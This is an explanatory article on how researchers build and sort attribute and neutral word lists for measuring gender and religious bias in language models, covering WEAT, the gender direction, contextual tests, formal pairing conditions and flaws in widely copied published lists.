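# Building paired word lists for measuring bias in language models, and telling attribute words from neutral ones

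## What word lists do in bias measurement

Language models learn social associations from their training text, along with grammar and facts. A model may link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, although neither word is gendered by definition. Researchers call such links social bias, and most attempts to measure them begin with lists of words. Some of the words refer to a group, such as "uncle" for men and "aunt" for women. Others, such as "science" or "ambitious", ought to favour no group. Researchers then check whether the model places, for example, "science" nearer to the male words than to the female ones.

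Each group that a measure compares is an attribute. For gender, most studies use two attributes, male and female. A word that refers to only one attribute is an attribute word, and a word that should show no preference for any attribute is a neutral word. "Uncle" and "aunt" are attribute words, and they form a word pair because they express the same concept for each group. With more than two groups, the pair becomes a tuple.

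Two teams developed the basic measures in 2016 and 2017, using a type of model that newer systems have since surpassed. Researchers still use the word lists and much of the arithmetic.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. The numbers act as coordinates, so each word has a position in a space that typically has 300 dimensions. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute the coordinates from the words that appear nearby in text, so words with similar neighbours end up close together. These embeddings are static, meaning each word has only one vector. For example, "man" has the same vector whether it refers to a male person, humanity or staffing a station.

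ELMo and BERT, two models from 2018, produce contextual embeddings. They compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, and the vector depends on the rest of the sentence. Today's large language models do the same inside their layers.

The usual yardstick for closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To obtain it, one multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

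cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (length of x × length of y)

The cosine of two word vectors runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. A single cosine reveals little about bias. As Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, "nurse" may lie close to "woman" simply because both words concern human beings, in which case it is also fairly close to "man". A difference between the two distances suggests bias.

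### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) turned such differences into a statistical test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They based it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people pair concepts under time pressure and faster responses indicate a stronger association. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

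WEAT needs four sets of words. One of the gender tests compares eight science words (among them "physics", "experiment" and "NASA") with eight arts words ("poetry", "dance", "novel"), using eight male terms and eight female terms. Call the science words X, the arts words Y, the male terms A and the female terms B. The association of a single word w with the two gendered sets is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

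In an example with invented numbers, A contains only "he" and "man", and B contains only "she" and "woman". The word "physics" has cosines of 0.30 with "he", 0.26 with "man", 0.18 with "she" and 0.22 with "woman". The male mean is 0.28 and the female mean is 0.20, so the association score is 0.08, which means "physics" leans male in this embedding.

The test statistic adds up the scores of the science words and subtracts the sum for the arts words:

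s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

A positive value means that science leans further towards the male terms than the arts do. Because the comparison is relative, the statistic would be zero if both sets leaned male by the same amount.

The researchers run a permutation test to find out whether chance could produce the result. They pool the sixteen science and arts words, divide the pool into two sets of eight in every possible way (there are 12,870), and recompute the statistic for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger statistic than the real one. The effect size is the difference between the mean scores of X and Y, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all sixteen words. It cannot exceed 2, because any gap between the two sets also increases the standard deviation.

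On GloVe vectors computed from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text, the science and arts test gave an effect size of 1.24. A similar test with mathematics in place of science gave 1.06, and a test of male and female first names against career and family words gave 1.81. Caliskan and colleagues warn that these values do not mean what they would in psychology, because the "subjects" are words, not people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

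Most words have several meanings, so comparing two single words is noisy. Caliskan and colleagues therefore used a small set of words for each concept, taken from earlier psychological studies.

### The gender direction and direct bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues dealt with the same noise differently. They started from ten pairs. Three consist of pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two of family words (mother–father and daughter–son), four of general words for the two genders (woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy and female–male), and one of first names (Mary–John). For each pair, they subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The ten differences do not point in quite the same direction, as they would if gender were all that separated the words in each pair. The pairs carry different associations, some words have extra senses (one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother"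 it), and counts from a finite body of text contain random error.

Principal component analysis extracts what the differences have in common. It finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such line at right angles to it, and so on. The first line accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences, and it stood out far more than the first line does for ten random vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the vector g of length 1 along this line as the gender direction.

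Direct bias is then an average over a set N of neutral words:

DirectBias = (1 / number of words in N) × sum of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over all w in N

The cosine is the word's projection on the gender direction g, or how far the word lies along it. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so male-leaning and female-leaning words do not cancel out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0 even a slight overlap with g counts as full bias, and at c = 1 the formula gives the average size of the projections.

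For 327 occupation words and c = 1, Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained an average of 0.08, which they took as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. That reading may be a little generous, because two random directions in 300 dimensions already have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05. The gender component is easier to see in individual words. On the simpler line from "she" to "he", "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" extreme. The team also asked crowd workers to judge such words, and used the gender direction to alter the embedding.

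### No number without two lists

Both measures require someone to decide first which words are gendered and which should be neutral. The formulas used by Bolukbasi and colleagues take the word pairs and the neutral words as inputs. The researchers listed gender-specific words, beginning with 218 that they derived from dictionary definitions, and treated the rest of the vocabulary as neutral. They describe the choice of words as subjective.

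Sorting words into attribute and neutral lists matters because the distances between word vectors alone cannot separate bias from meaning. "Brother" lies closer to "man" than to "woman", but this isn't considered bias because being male is part of the word's meaning. "Nurse" lies closer to "woman", and that is considered bias. The same formula applies to both words, so the list each word is on determines whether its result counts as bias.

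Caliskan and colleagues computed gender scores for 50 occupation words and found that they correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, based on American labour statistics from 2015. One can read this as a faithful record of who does which job, or as a fault in a system that will screen job applications. The accuracy of the scores doesn't settle which reading is right. Putting "nurse" on the neutral list means adopting a norm that the word should not be associated more with one gender than another.

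Antoniak and Mimno (2021) note in *Bad Seeds*, a study of the word lists in 18 highly cited papers, that WEAT and the principal component method both need two sets of words, but only the principal component method needs matched pairs. Shuffling the male terms within their set does not change a WEAT score, because the score depends only on averages. In the principal component method, the same shuffle would pair "mother" with "boy" and change the differences used to find the gender direction.

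### From single words to sentences

A contextual model has no single vector for "brother", so researchers had to adapt the tests. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put each listed word into bland sentences such as "This is Katie" or "There is love" and applied the WEAT formulas to the vectors of whole sentences, a method they called the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). For first names with career and family words, the effect size was 1.74 with averaged GloVe vectors and 0.08 with BERT.

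May and colleagues advise against reading that as progress, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence. Some of its results were also odd. BERT showed a highly significant association for mathematics and arts (p = 10⁻⁵) but no significant association for science and arts (p = 0.14), though the two tests concern nearly the same stereotype. One explanation they offer is that cosine similarity does not suit the newer models.

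Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) supplied evidence for that suspicion in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. WEAT on BERT embeddings produced no result significant at the 0.01 level. They then replaced WEAT's cosine measure with BERT's own task, predicting a hidden word. For "programmer", they hid the first word of "he is a programmer" and recorded the probability that BERT gave to "he". Next they hid "programmer" too and recorded the probability of "he" again, which shows how likely BERT is to predict "he" in any such sentence. The association is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and the bias score is the difference between the associations for "he" and "she". This method found significant associations in all five categories they tested, including the three on gender. Like WEAT, it still required gendered words and a list of supposedly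 neutral ones.

### What "attribute" means

The literature uses the word "attribute" inconsistently. WEAT distinguishes target words from attribute words. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) defines the target sets as those between which one wants to measure bias, and the attribute sets as those towards which the bias runs. Gendered words can be either. When Caliskan and colleagues test first names against career and family, the names are the targets, but when they test science against arts, the male and female terms are the attributes. They also describe the permutation test inconsistently, reshuffling attribute words in the prose and target words in the formula.

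Later authors settled on definitions of the terms, but their definitions differ. Kurita and colleagues use "attribute" only for the profession or trait. In *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022), the attribute words are "he" and "she". In *ADEPT* (2022), Yang, Yu and colleagues apply the term to the group itself, so gender has the attributes "female" and "male".

| Work | Gendered words | Other words |
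|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues, career and family | target | attribute |
| Caliskan and colleagues, science and arts | attribute | target |
| Kurita and colleagues | target | attribute |
| *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* | attribute | target |
| Yang and colleagues | attribute word | neutral word |

From here on, "attribute" means the group and "attribute words" means the words that refer to it, following Yang and colleagues.

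### Where the lists are now

Static embeddings are now a minor part of the field, but studies of current systems still use word lists for three main purposes.

The simplest use of a word list is counting. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, divide the number of masculine, feminine or neutral terms in a model's output by the total number of words. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) sorts model responses with a list of 17 masculine and 18 feminine terms. It notes that a matched word may refer to a client or relative, or appear in a quotation, and that a response without any listed word isn't necessarily neutral. How often gendered terms appear also depends heavily on the kind of text. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports gender-identifying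 terms in 11 to 13 per cent of the messages that models wrote, but in 73 to 98 per cent of the arguments.

Word lists are also used to change training data. In counterfactual data augmentation, developers add copies of training sentences with each attribute word replaced by its partner, so that "she is an engineer" appears as often as "he is an engineer". *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) compares a model trained on such swapped text with an untreated baseline and with a model trained on sentences rewritten by a language model. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) is a recent attempt to refine the method. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, moved the swap to a later stage of training, in which a second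 model, called a reward model, scores the language model's answers and the scores guide reinforcement learning. These scores can depend on the gender in the prompt, so the team uses fixed rules to rewrite an answer about a female patient as one about a male patient, then scores it under the matching prompt. A word list alone is not enough for this rewriting, because "her" becomes "him" in some sentences and "his" in others.

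The most recent use of word lists is to find where a large model encodes gender. Some of this work uses methods similar to the gender direction. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) places about 100,000 English words and phrases on an axis between female and male in 12 models, from static embeddings to frontier systems. In all 12, more abstract terms tend to fall closer to the male end, with an average correlation of −0.17 between male association and concreteness.

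You and colleagues looked for individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, that respond mainly to one category of terms. They had a language model write sentences around listed gendered terms and their neutral equivalents, then used these to search Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two open models from 2024. With the larger of their two datasets, most of these neurons were in the first three layers.

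Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) applied word lists to images in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They showed four models images of workers whose gender was impossible to tell, mapped each image patch's internal vector into the model's word-embedding space, and found its 20 nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, among listed male and female words. The score is the balance of male and female neighbours. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the patches leaned female, but the model answered "male" when forced to choose. As a check, they randomly reassigned the labels "male" and "female" among the listed words, and 98 per cent of the signal disappeared.

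## The conditions a pairwise word list has to meet

ADEPT, the debiasing method of Yang and colleagues, trains a model until neutral words relate similarly to every group. The method needs word lists before training, so Yang and colleagues define the requirements for these lists. Their definition is explicit enough to use for testing candidate words.

### The formal definition

Suppose a bias involves d attributes. With male and female, d is 2. Yang and colleagues define one tuple, or ordered list, of neutral words, and one tuple of attribute words for each group. Every attribute tuple has the same number of words, g (a count here, unrelated to the gender direction):

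W(i) = (w₁(i), w₂(i), …, w_g(i)) for each attribute i from 1 to d

In their example, the male tuple is (uncle, father, brother) and the female tuple is (aunt, mother, sister), so g is 3. The tuples can be arranged in a table with a column for each group and a row for each concept. The neutral words are not in this table. They need no partners, and there can be any number of them.

The definition contains four conditions:

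- Neutrality: a neutral word is a noun or adjective that should show no preference for any attribute, such as "science" or "ambitious".
- Exclusivity: an attribute word goes with its own attribute and with none of the others. "Uncle" and "masculine" qualify as male words, but "parent" does not.
- A shared index of concepts: words in the same position express the same concept. In the example, the concepts are "parent's sibling", "parent" and "sibling".
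- Sameness of form: words in the same position have the same form. Yang and colleagues don't spell out what "form" covers, but number, case and part of speech are the natural reading. "Uncle" goes with "aunt", not with "aunts".

The last two conditions together make up alignment. Neutrality differs from the other conditions because it is a norm, so "science" stays on the neutral list even if it often appears near male words. Exclusivity depends on facts about English. For example, "parent" can't go in the male column because speakers also call mothers "parents".

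### What alignment is for, and looser definitions

Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate the purpose of matched pairs with a deliberately crude calculation. Suppose the vector for "grandmother" were simply "wise" plus "gal", and the vector for "grandfather" were "wise" plus "guy". Then

grandmother − grandfather = (wise + gal) − (wise + guy) = gal − guy

Subtracting the vectors of two paired words should cancel the meaning they share and leave only gender. Any other difference between the words also remains, so "aunts" minus "uncle" would contain the plural as well as gender. Real vectors don't cancel this cleanly, but a gender direction relies on the same principle. Swapping words in sentences also requires pairs that differ only in gender, because replacing "uncle" with "aunts" in "my uncle is a teacher" produces "my aunts is a teacher".

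Bolukbasi and colleagues require less than Yang and colleagues do. Their pairs are words "whose definitions differ mainly in gender", and they set no condition on grammatical form. "Mainly" allows some leeway, and one of their ten pairs is Mary–John, two names with no definitions to compare.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, extended the gender direction from words to whole sentences. They require the words in each tuple to have equivalent meanings except for the attribute. Read literally, this is stricter than "mainly", but they use the same ten gender pairs, including John and Mary. Their requirement also leaves out grammatical form.

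The definitions also differ in whether a word can be left off both lists. Yang and colleagues allow this, which matters for several ordinary words, but Bolukbasi and colleagues sort every word into one of two categories.

### Sorting ten candidates

Take ten candidates for a gender list: uncle, parent, nurse, actor, actress, her, beard, governess, masculine and science.

Yang and colleagues give "science" as an example of a neutral word. "Nurse" also meets the neutrality condition, since men and women hold the job under the same title, and Bolukbasi and colleagues want the word to be equally far from "he" and "she". "Parent" fails the exclusivity condition but can still go on the neutral list. In the attribute table, it can only name the row that contains "father" and "mother".

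"Uncle" is exclusive to men, and "aunt" matches it in concept and form. "Masculine" also meets the conditions, with "feminine" as its partner, but it is a less secure choice because a woman can be called masculine. The 218 gender-specific words that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose include "macho" but not "masculine".

"Actress" meets the exclusivity condition because it refers only to women. "Actor" fails it because people now use the word for women as well. Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, left the pair out of their reference list of gendered nouns for this reason. The 218 words include "actress" but not "actor". But when Bolukbasi and colleagues' program proposed that actress is to actor as she is to he, nine of ten crowd workers found the analogy appropriate.

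Swapping such a pair can produce mismatched sentences. The swap list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) contains manager–manageress, poet–poetess and hunter–huntress, and the procedure replaces a listed word wherever it occurs. If the pronouns change too, "the manager finished her shift" becomes "the manageress finished his shift". The list also pairs the singular "baron" with the plural "baronesses".

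"Governess" and "governor" aren't a pair in the way "princess" and "prince" are, even though both are singular nouns and the female one has the usual "-ess" ending. A governess teaches children in a private household, while a governor runs a state or a prison, and "governor" isn't exclusively male. "Tutor" is closer in meaning but also fits both men and women, so "governess" is an exclusively female word with no partner.

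"Beard", by contrast, has no partner because there is no female equivalent to name. Bolukbasi and colleagues list "beard" and "uterus" as words that are arguably gender-specific but impossible to pair. Their analogy program paired "beard" with "wig", but it did better with other words about the body. All ten crowd workers accepted "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" as a pair, and nine accepted "estrogen" and "testosterone". Researchers can still count an unpaired word in a text or exempt it from debiasing, but they cannot use it in a list of pairs.

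"Her" is a problem for a pairwise list because it can correspond to either "him" or "his". *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) explains that the feminine pronoun has the same spelling in the object and possessive forms, while the masculine one does not. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), "her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", which requires both masculine forms.

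"His" also has two counterparts, "her" in "his book" and "hers" in "the book is his". The usual remedy is a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word's grammatical role. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) describes using a tagger for "her" but always changing "his" to "her", on the grounds that "hers" is rarely the right replacement.

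Tagging helps separate the two uses of "her" in sentences, but a static embedding combines them in one vector. The difference between the vectors for "her" and "his", a pair that Bolukbasi and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both include, therefore reflects some grammar as well as gender. Nouns can also have more than one counterpart. Bartl and Leavy's reference list matches "nun" with both "monk" and "friar", and "countess" with both "count" and "earl".

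If "her" takes two rows, the attribute table looks like this:

| Concept | Form | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| parent's sibling | singular noun | uncle | aunt |
| typical of the gender | adjective | masculine | feminine |
| person already mentioned | object pronoun | him | her |
| person already mentioned | possessive before a noun | his | her |

Only three of the ten candidates are in the table. "Science", "nurse", "parent" and "actor" can go on the neutral list. "Actress", "governess" and "beard" belong on neither list, although all three relate to gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues' two-way division would require each of them to be either gender-specific or neutral, and "actress" and "beard" are among the 218 gender-specific words.

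### Three religions

The definition works for any number of groups, at least on paper. For religion, Yang and colleagues take their triplets from Liang and colleagues, who list six:

| Concept | Judaism | Christianity | Islam |
|---|---|---|---|
| name of the religion | Judaism | Christianity | Islam |
| adjective | Jewish | Christian | Muslim |
| believers | Jews | Christians | Muslims |
| scripture | Torah | Bible | Quran |
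| place of worship | synagogue | church | mosque |
| religious office | rabbi | priest | imam |

The triplet (synagogue, church, mosque) meets the conditions fairly well. All three words are singular nouns for a building where a congregation worships, and each usually indicates one religion. But "church" also means an institution, as in "the Church opposed the law". "Synagogue" and "mosque" have no equally common second sense, so many of the "church" sentences a contextual model processes would have no counterpart in the other columns.

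The triple (rabbi, priest, imam) is harder to defend because the three religious offices involve different work. A rabbi is mainly a teacher and interpreter of religious law, a priest administers sacraments, and an imam leads prayers. Many Protestant churches have ministers or pastors instead of priests, so "priest" covers only part of Christianity.

Whether "priest" is exclusive to Christianity depends on which religions are being compared. Yang and colleagues require only that a word not belong to another attribute on the list, so the existence of Hindu priests doesn't matter in a comparison of Judaism, Christianity and Islam. It does matter in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025), which criticises existing lists for covering only these three religions and adds Buddhism and Hinduism. Even among the three, "priest" is strongly associated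 with Christianity in modern English but not strictly exclusive to it, because the Hebrew Bible describes the priests of the Temple in Jerusalem at length.

"Torah" and "Bible" overlap more directly. The Torah is the first five books of the Bible, and both Jews and Christians use the word "Bible" for their scriptures. "Bible" does not meet the exclusivity condition if that condition means a word can never refer to another group's religion.

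Adding groups makes the rows harder to fill. Going from three religions to five raises the number of two-way comparisons from three to ten, and every row needs two more words. For places of worship, the everyday English word is "temple" for both Hindus and Buddhists, so neither column could use it. "Mandir" and "vihara" are more specific, but they are rare in English text, and a model may have learned little about them. A third gender column would also need a word in every row.

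Görge and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because they count words instead of subtracting vectors. They recommend including counterparts such as "bride" and "groom" where these exist, but do not require them. However, exclusivity is one of their six criteria for individual words, so their lists should not include ambiguous words.

### Exclusive by which standard?

Yang and colleagues say that an attribute word is associated with one attribute and not with the others. This definition doesn't specify what kind of association counts. A word might be tied to only one attribute by its dictionary meaning, by how people use it, or by what it brings to mind.

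Bolukbasi and colleagues searched WordNet, a lexical database, for words whose definitions contain terms such as "female", "man" or "wife", then reviewed the hundreds of results by hand. The results included "mating", because its definition mentions both a male and a female, and "vest", because WordNet defines it as a men's undergarment. They classed all clothing as neutral despite such definitions, because people of every gender wear any given type.

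Bartl and Leavy tried to automate the dictionary test. Their program looks up a noun in WordNet, Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com and counts the male and female terms in up to four definitions from each. For each dictionary, it labels the noun with the gender that has more terms, or as neutral if the counts are equal. A vote across the three dictionaries then decides the final label. The program matched human labels for 87 per cent of the 134 nouns on the reference list and 84 per cent of 515 nouns from Wikipedia.

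Most of the program's mistakes come from what lexicographers chose to write, which can differ from how people use a word. The program labelled "nurse" and "soprano" female, although Bartl and Leavy consider both neutral. It labelled "pope" neutral, probably because the definitions leave unstated that popes are men. WordNet defines "businessman" as a person engaged in business, a definition that dates from when the word covered everyone, so the program needed a separate rule for words ending in "-man". The mistake with "widow" is only a flaw in the counting. WordNet defines a widow as a woman whose husband is dead, so "woman" and "husband" cancel out.

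A word can also be gendered in one sense and neutral in another, and a list of spellings can't distinguish the two. Bartl and Leavy give the example of "colt", which is male when it means a young horse and neutral when it means a pistol. Bolukbasi and colleagues point to "nursing", which is neutral as a profession but not when it means breastfeeding.

Under the usage standard, a word's gender depends on whom speakers actually refer to with it. This standard rules out "actor" as a male word and admits "businessman", now that "businesswoman" and "businessperson" are common. It is difficult to apply by counting because writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", while "female quarterback" is more frequent than "male quarterback". Counting these phrases would therefore classify "nurse"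 as more male than "quarterback".

Association is the broadest standard, because even words that don't refer to people can evoke a gender. In *Stereotypically thinking*, Jankowiak, Naranowicz and colleagues (2024) had 317 people rate Polish or English nouns, 240 in each language, for femininity and masculinity on separate seven-point scales. They excluded nouns that refer to gender directly, such as "boy" and "queen". Among the English nouns, "fashion" and "lullaby" were in the feminine group and "hammer" and "wallet" were in the masculine group. The ratings confirmed that such nouns carry gender stereotypes in both languages.

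Words are also associated with gender to different degrees. In *The Glasgow Norms* (2018), Scott, Keitel and colleagues collected gender ratings for 5,553 English words from about 33 raters per word. The average rating was 4.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. People agree well on these judgements. For 336 words that an earlier study had also covered, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.96. But the scale has no natural point at which a word becomes exclusively male or female, so anyone who builds a list from such ratings has to pick a cut-off.

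The three standards sort the same words differently:

| Word | Dictionary meaning | Usage | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| uncle | male | male | male |
| actor | neutral | neutral | male by default |
| businessman | neutral in WordNet | male | male |
| nurse | female by Bartl and Leavy's count | neutral | female |
| beard | male | mostly male, with exceptions | male |
| science | neutral | neutral | male, compared with the arts |

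Association is the least suitable of the three for measuring bias. It would put "nurse" in the female column, where its closeness to "woman" would count as part of its meaning, as it does for "queen". The results would then no longer show the stereotype. Dictionary meaning avoids most of this problem, but definitions that are outdated or repeat a stereotype need to be corrected by hand.

Classing a gendered word as neutral can also do harm, because a debiasing method would then try to remove its gender. Liang and colleagues warn against doing this to "grandmother". Bolukbasi and colleagues classed doubtful words as neutral because they had web search in mind, where a slight gender association could push a woman's page down the rankings. They advise choosing the list to suit the application.

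## What published word lists contain and where they came from

Researchers often reuse a list from an earlier paper instead of choosing one to suit the application. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers and tried to find out where each came from. Besides gender and race, the lists cover concepts such as social class, career and unpleasantness. The longest has 1,460 words.

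### Seven kinds of source

The lists came from seven kinds of source. The counts below add up to 32, not 18, because some papers used more than one.

| Source | Papers | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texts under study | 7 | the words are frequent in those texts | words with unintended effects get in unless someone cleans the list |
| Earlier bias research | 7 | other teams have tried the words on many texts | frequency and meaning may differ in a new text |
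| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | earlier studies validated the words | researchers may skip checks of their own |
| Choice by hand | 5 | precision | the researchers' own biases |
| Dictionaries and other lexical resources | 3 | earlier rounds of validation | the words may not suit a new subject |
| Crowd workers | 2 | current associations | popular stereotypes end up in the list |
| Government population data | 2 | figures on real names and jobs | mostly American data and crude categories |

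Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 18 papers again for *[Re] Badder Seeds*, a reproduction study, and confirmed these counts.

Some of the worst entries come from Empath, a text-analysis tool from 2016. Its makers had crowd workers check the words. Its list for domestic work includes "mom", "mum" and "nanny", but not "dad". A researcher who used it to test whether a model links women with housework would get a partly circular result, because "mom" is a female word. Empath's list for ugliness includes "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled", so descriptions of old people would score as uglier, whatever the writer thought of them.

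Lists from psychology have problems too. The unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues used include "cancer", "jail" and "poverty". Antoniak and Mimno point out that "cancer" may be more common in texts about some groups than others, so a high score could reflect illness instead of hostility.

Garg and colleagues (2018) used census data to compile 20 surnames for Black Americans and 20 for white Americans, but 19 of the names are on both lists. The only difference is that one list has "Howard" where the other has "Nelson". WEAT compares averages, so the shared names cancel out, leaving one twentieth of the difference between "Howard" and "Nelson", which can't reveal much about race. Garg and colleagues noted that the census data could not separate some racial categories.

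Antoniak and Mimno often could not tell why researchers had chosen particular words. Some lists existed only inside program code. For one paper they never found the full list, and for several others they could not tell which list went with which experiment. They published a catalogue of all 178 lists, with the source and any stated reason for each. They also recommend that researchers document every word list and explain its design, including how they define the concept it represents.

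### One gender list and its copies

Bolukbasi and colleagues published one of the most widely used gender lists, with ten pairs, in 2016, and Liang and colleagues reused all ten in 2020. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) print another, with 57 pairs, in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, which compares five ways of debiasing language models. They credit the pairs to "Zhao et al., 2018". The 57 include all of Bolukbasi and colleagues' pairs except Mary–John. That overlap doesn't prove copying, since anyone listing gendered English words would think of "he" and "she".

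The credit is ambiguous because Jieyu Zhao was the first author of two 2018 papers that came with gender lists. Meade and colleagues list only one of them in their bibliography, the paper by Zhao, Wang and colleagues. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* tests programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. These programs were more accurate when the pronoun matched the stereotype for an occupation, and the team used data augmentation as part of the remedy.

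The list in the other paper, *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, contains rarer pairs, such as countryman–countrywoman, fraternal–sororal, divo–diva and bachelor–spinster. None of these four is among the 57 pairs.

Later papers draw on both lists. *FineDeb* (Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues, 2023), which presents another debiasing method, cites the second paper, and its sample of gender pairs includes all four of the rarer ones. The citation "Zhao et al., 2018" therefore leads to a different list in *FineDeb* than in Meade and colleagues' survey.

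*Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* merges word files from both Zhao projects into a list of 388 words. Its footnotes mistakenly swap the labels of the male and female files, but this doesn't affect the merged list. A random sample of 50 words includes "beards", "hens", "womb" and "testosterone". Such words would be hard to pair, but this method doesn't need pairs because it uses the word vectors themselves rather than the differences between them.

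Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) also reused the list of 57 pairs in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, where they state that they use the same words as Meade and colleagues. Their list has the same pairs in the same order, except that it lacks airmen–airwomen. This omission was probably an accident, since airman–airwoman is still there. The copying would be easy to spot even without the acknowledgement, because both lists contain the spelling "maam" and pair "guy" with both "gal" and "girl".

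### Where the copied pairs fail

Most of the 57 pairs, such as uncle–aunt and brothers–sisters, meet the conditions for alignment. These don't:

| Listed pairs | Problem |
|---|---|
| dude–chick | "chick" is often belittling and also means a young bird |
| guy–gal, guy–girl | "guy" has two partners, and a girl may be a child |
| sir–maam, sir–miss | "sir" has two partners, and "miss" is also a title for unmarried women |
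| mr.–mrs., mr.–ms. | "mr." has two partners, and "mrs." usually indicates marriage |
| gentleman–lady, lord–lady | "lady" has two partners, one of them a rank |
| him–her, his–her | "her" covers two grammatical forms |
| actor–actress | "actor" also refers to women |

Nine word forms, counting plurals, have two partners each: "guy", "guys", "sir", "mr.", "girl", "girls", "lady", "ladies" and "her". The list also has "grandson" but not "grandfather", and "policeman" but not "policemen".

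How much such faults matter depends on the method, and Meade and colleagues used the list for three. The first is counterfactual data augmentation, in which a program swaps words for their partners and has to choose when a word has two. If it stores only one partner per word, a swap may not be reversible. For example, "girl" could become "guy", and "guy" could then become "gal". Titles are a particular problem because the training text was Wikipedia. The list doesn't contain "Dame", the usual female counterpart of "Sir", so "Sir Isaac Newton" would become "Miss Isaac Newton" or "Maam Isaac Newton".

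Liang and colleagues developed the second method, SentenceDebias, which swaps words to create matched sentences and then finds the directions in which their vectors vary most. A bad pair therefore also affects the estimated gender direction. The third method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier to recognise gender in sentence vectors and then removes the information the classifier used. Its training sentences are sorted only by whether they contain a male word, a female word or neither. The words don't need to be paired, but it still matters that each refers to only one gender, because a sentence addressing a mixed group as "you guys" would count as male.

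A reader can spot such errors in a list, but measuring how much they change a score takes experiments like those of Antoniak and Mimno, who shuffled the pairs and compared different lists. For example, "chick" is a poor partner for "dude", but the pair may have almost no effect on a score computed from an encyclopedia, where both words are rare compared with "he" and "she". It could matter more in film dialogue.

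### Why English has so few exact pairs

Deleting a row would fix some of these problems, but others arise because English often has no female word that matches the male one in everything but gender.

One reason is the way English forms feminine nouns. Linguists call "actress" a marked form because it adds an ending to a basic word and has a narrower meaning. The ending creates an exclusively female word without making the basic word, "actor", exclusively male. "Host" and "hostess" follow the same pattern. A few male words about marriage are instead built on female ones, such as "widower" from "widow" and "bridegroom" from "bride". The list of 57 pairs uses the short form "groom", which can also mean a person who looks after horses.

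Titles are unequal because "Mrs" and "Miss", both from "mistress", came to distinguish married women from unmarried ones, while "Mr" applies to men whether or not they are married. "Ms", which spread in the 1970s, is a closer match for "Mr" but is rare in older texts. Pairing "Mr" with "Mrs" mixes marital status into the measurement. It can also produce odd sentences. If "bachelor" isn't on the swap list, "Mr Jones, a lifelong bachelor" becomes "Mrs Jones, a lifelong bachelor".

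Some pairs became less equal as the female word acquired a lower or sexual sense, a change linguists call semantic derogation. "Master" and "mistress" both meant a person in authority, but "mistress" later also came to mean a married man's lover. "Madam" can mean a woman who runs a brothel, but "sir" has no such sense. "Spinster" first meant a woman who spins thread, then an unmarried woman, and it now sounds pitying or contemptuous in a way that "bachelor" doesn't.

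The list from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* contains bachelor–spinster, sir–madam, wizards–witches and even the mismatched governors–governesses. Subtracting the vector for "spinster" from the vector for "bachelor" leaves a difference in respect as well as gender. A debiasing method that uses the pair may treat some of the contempt in "spinster" as part of what it means to be female.

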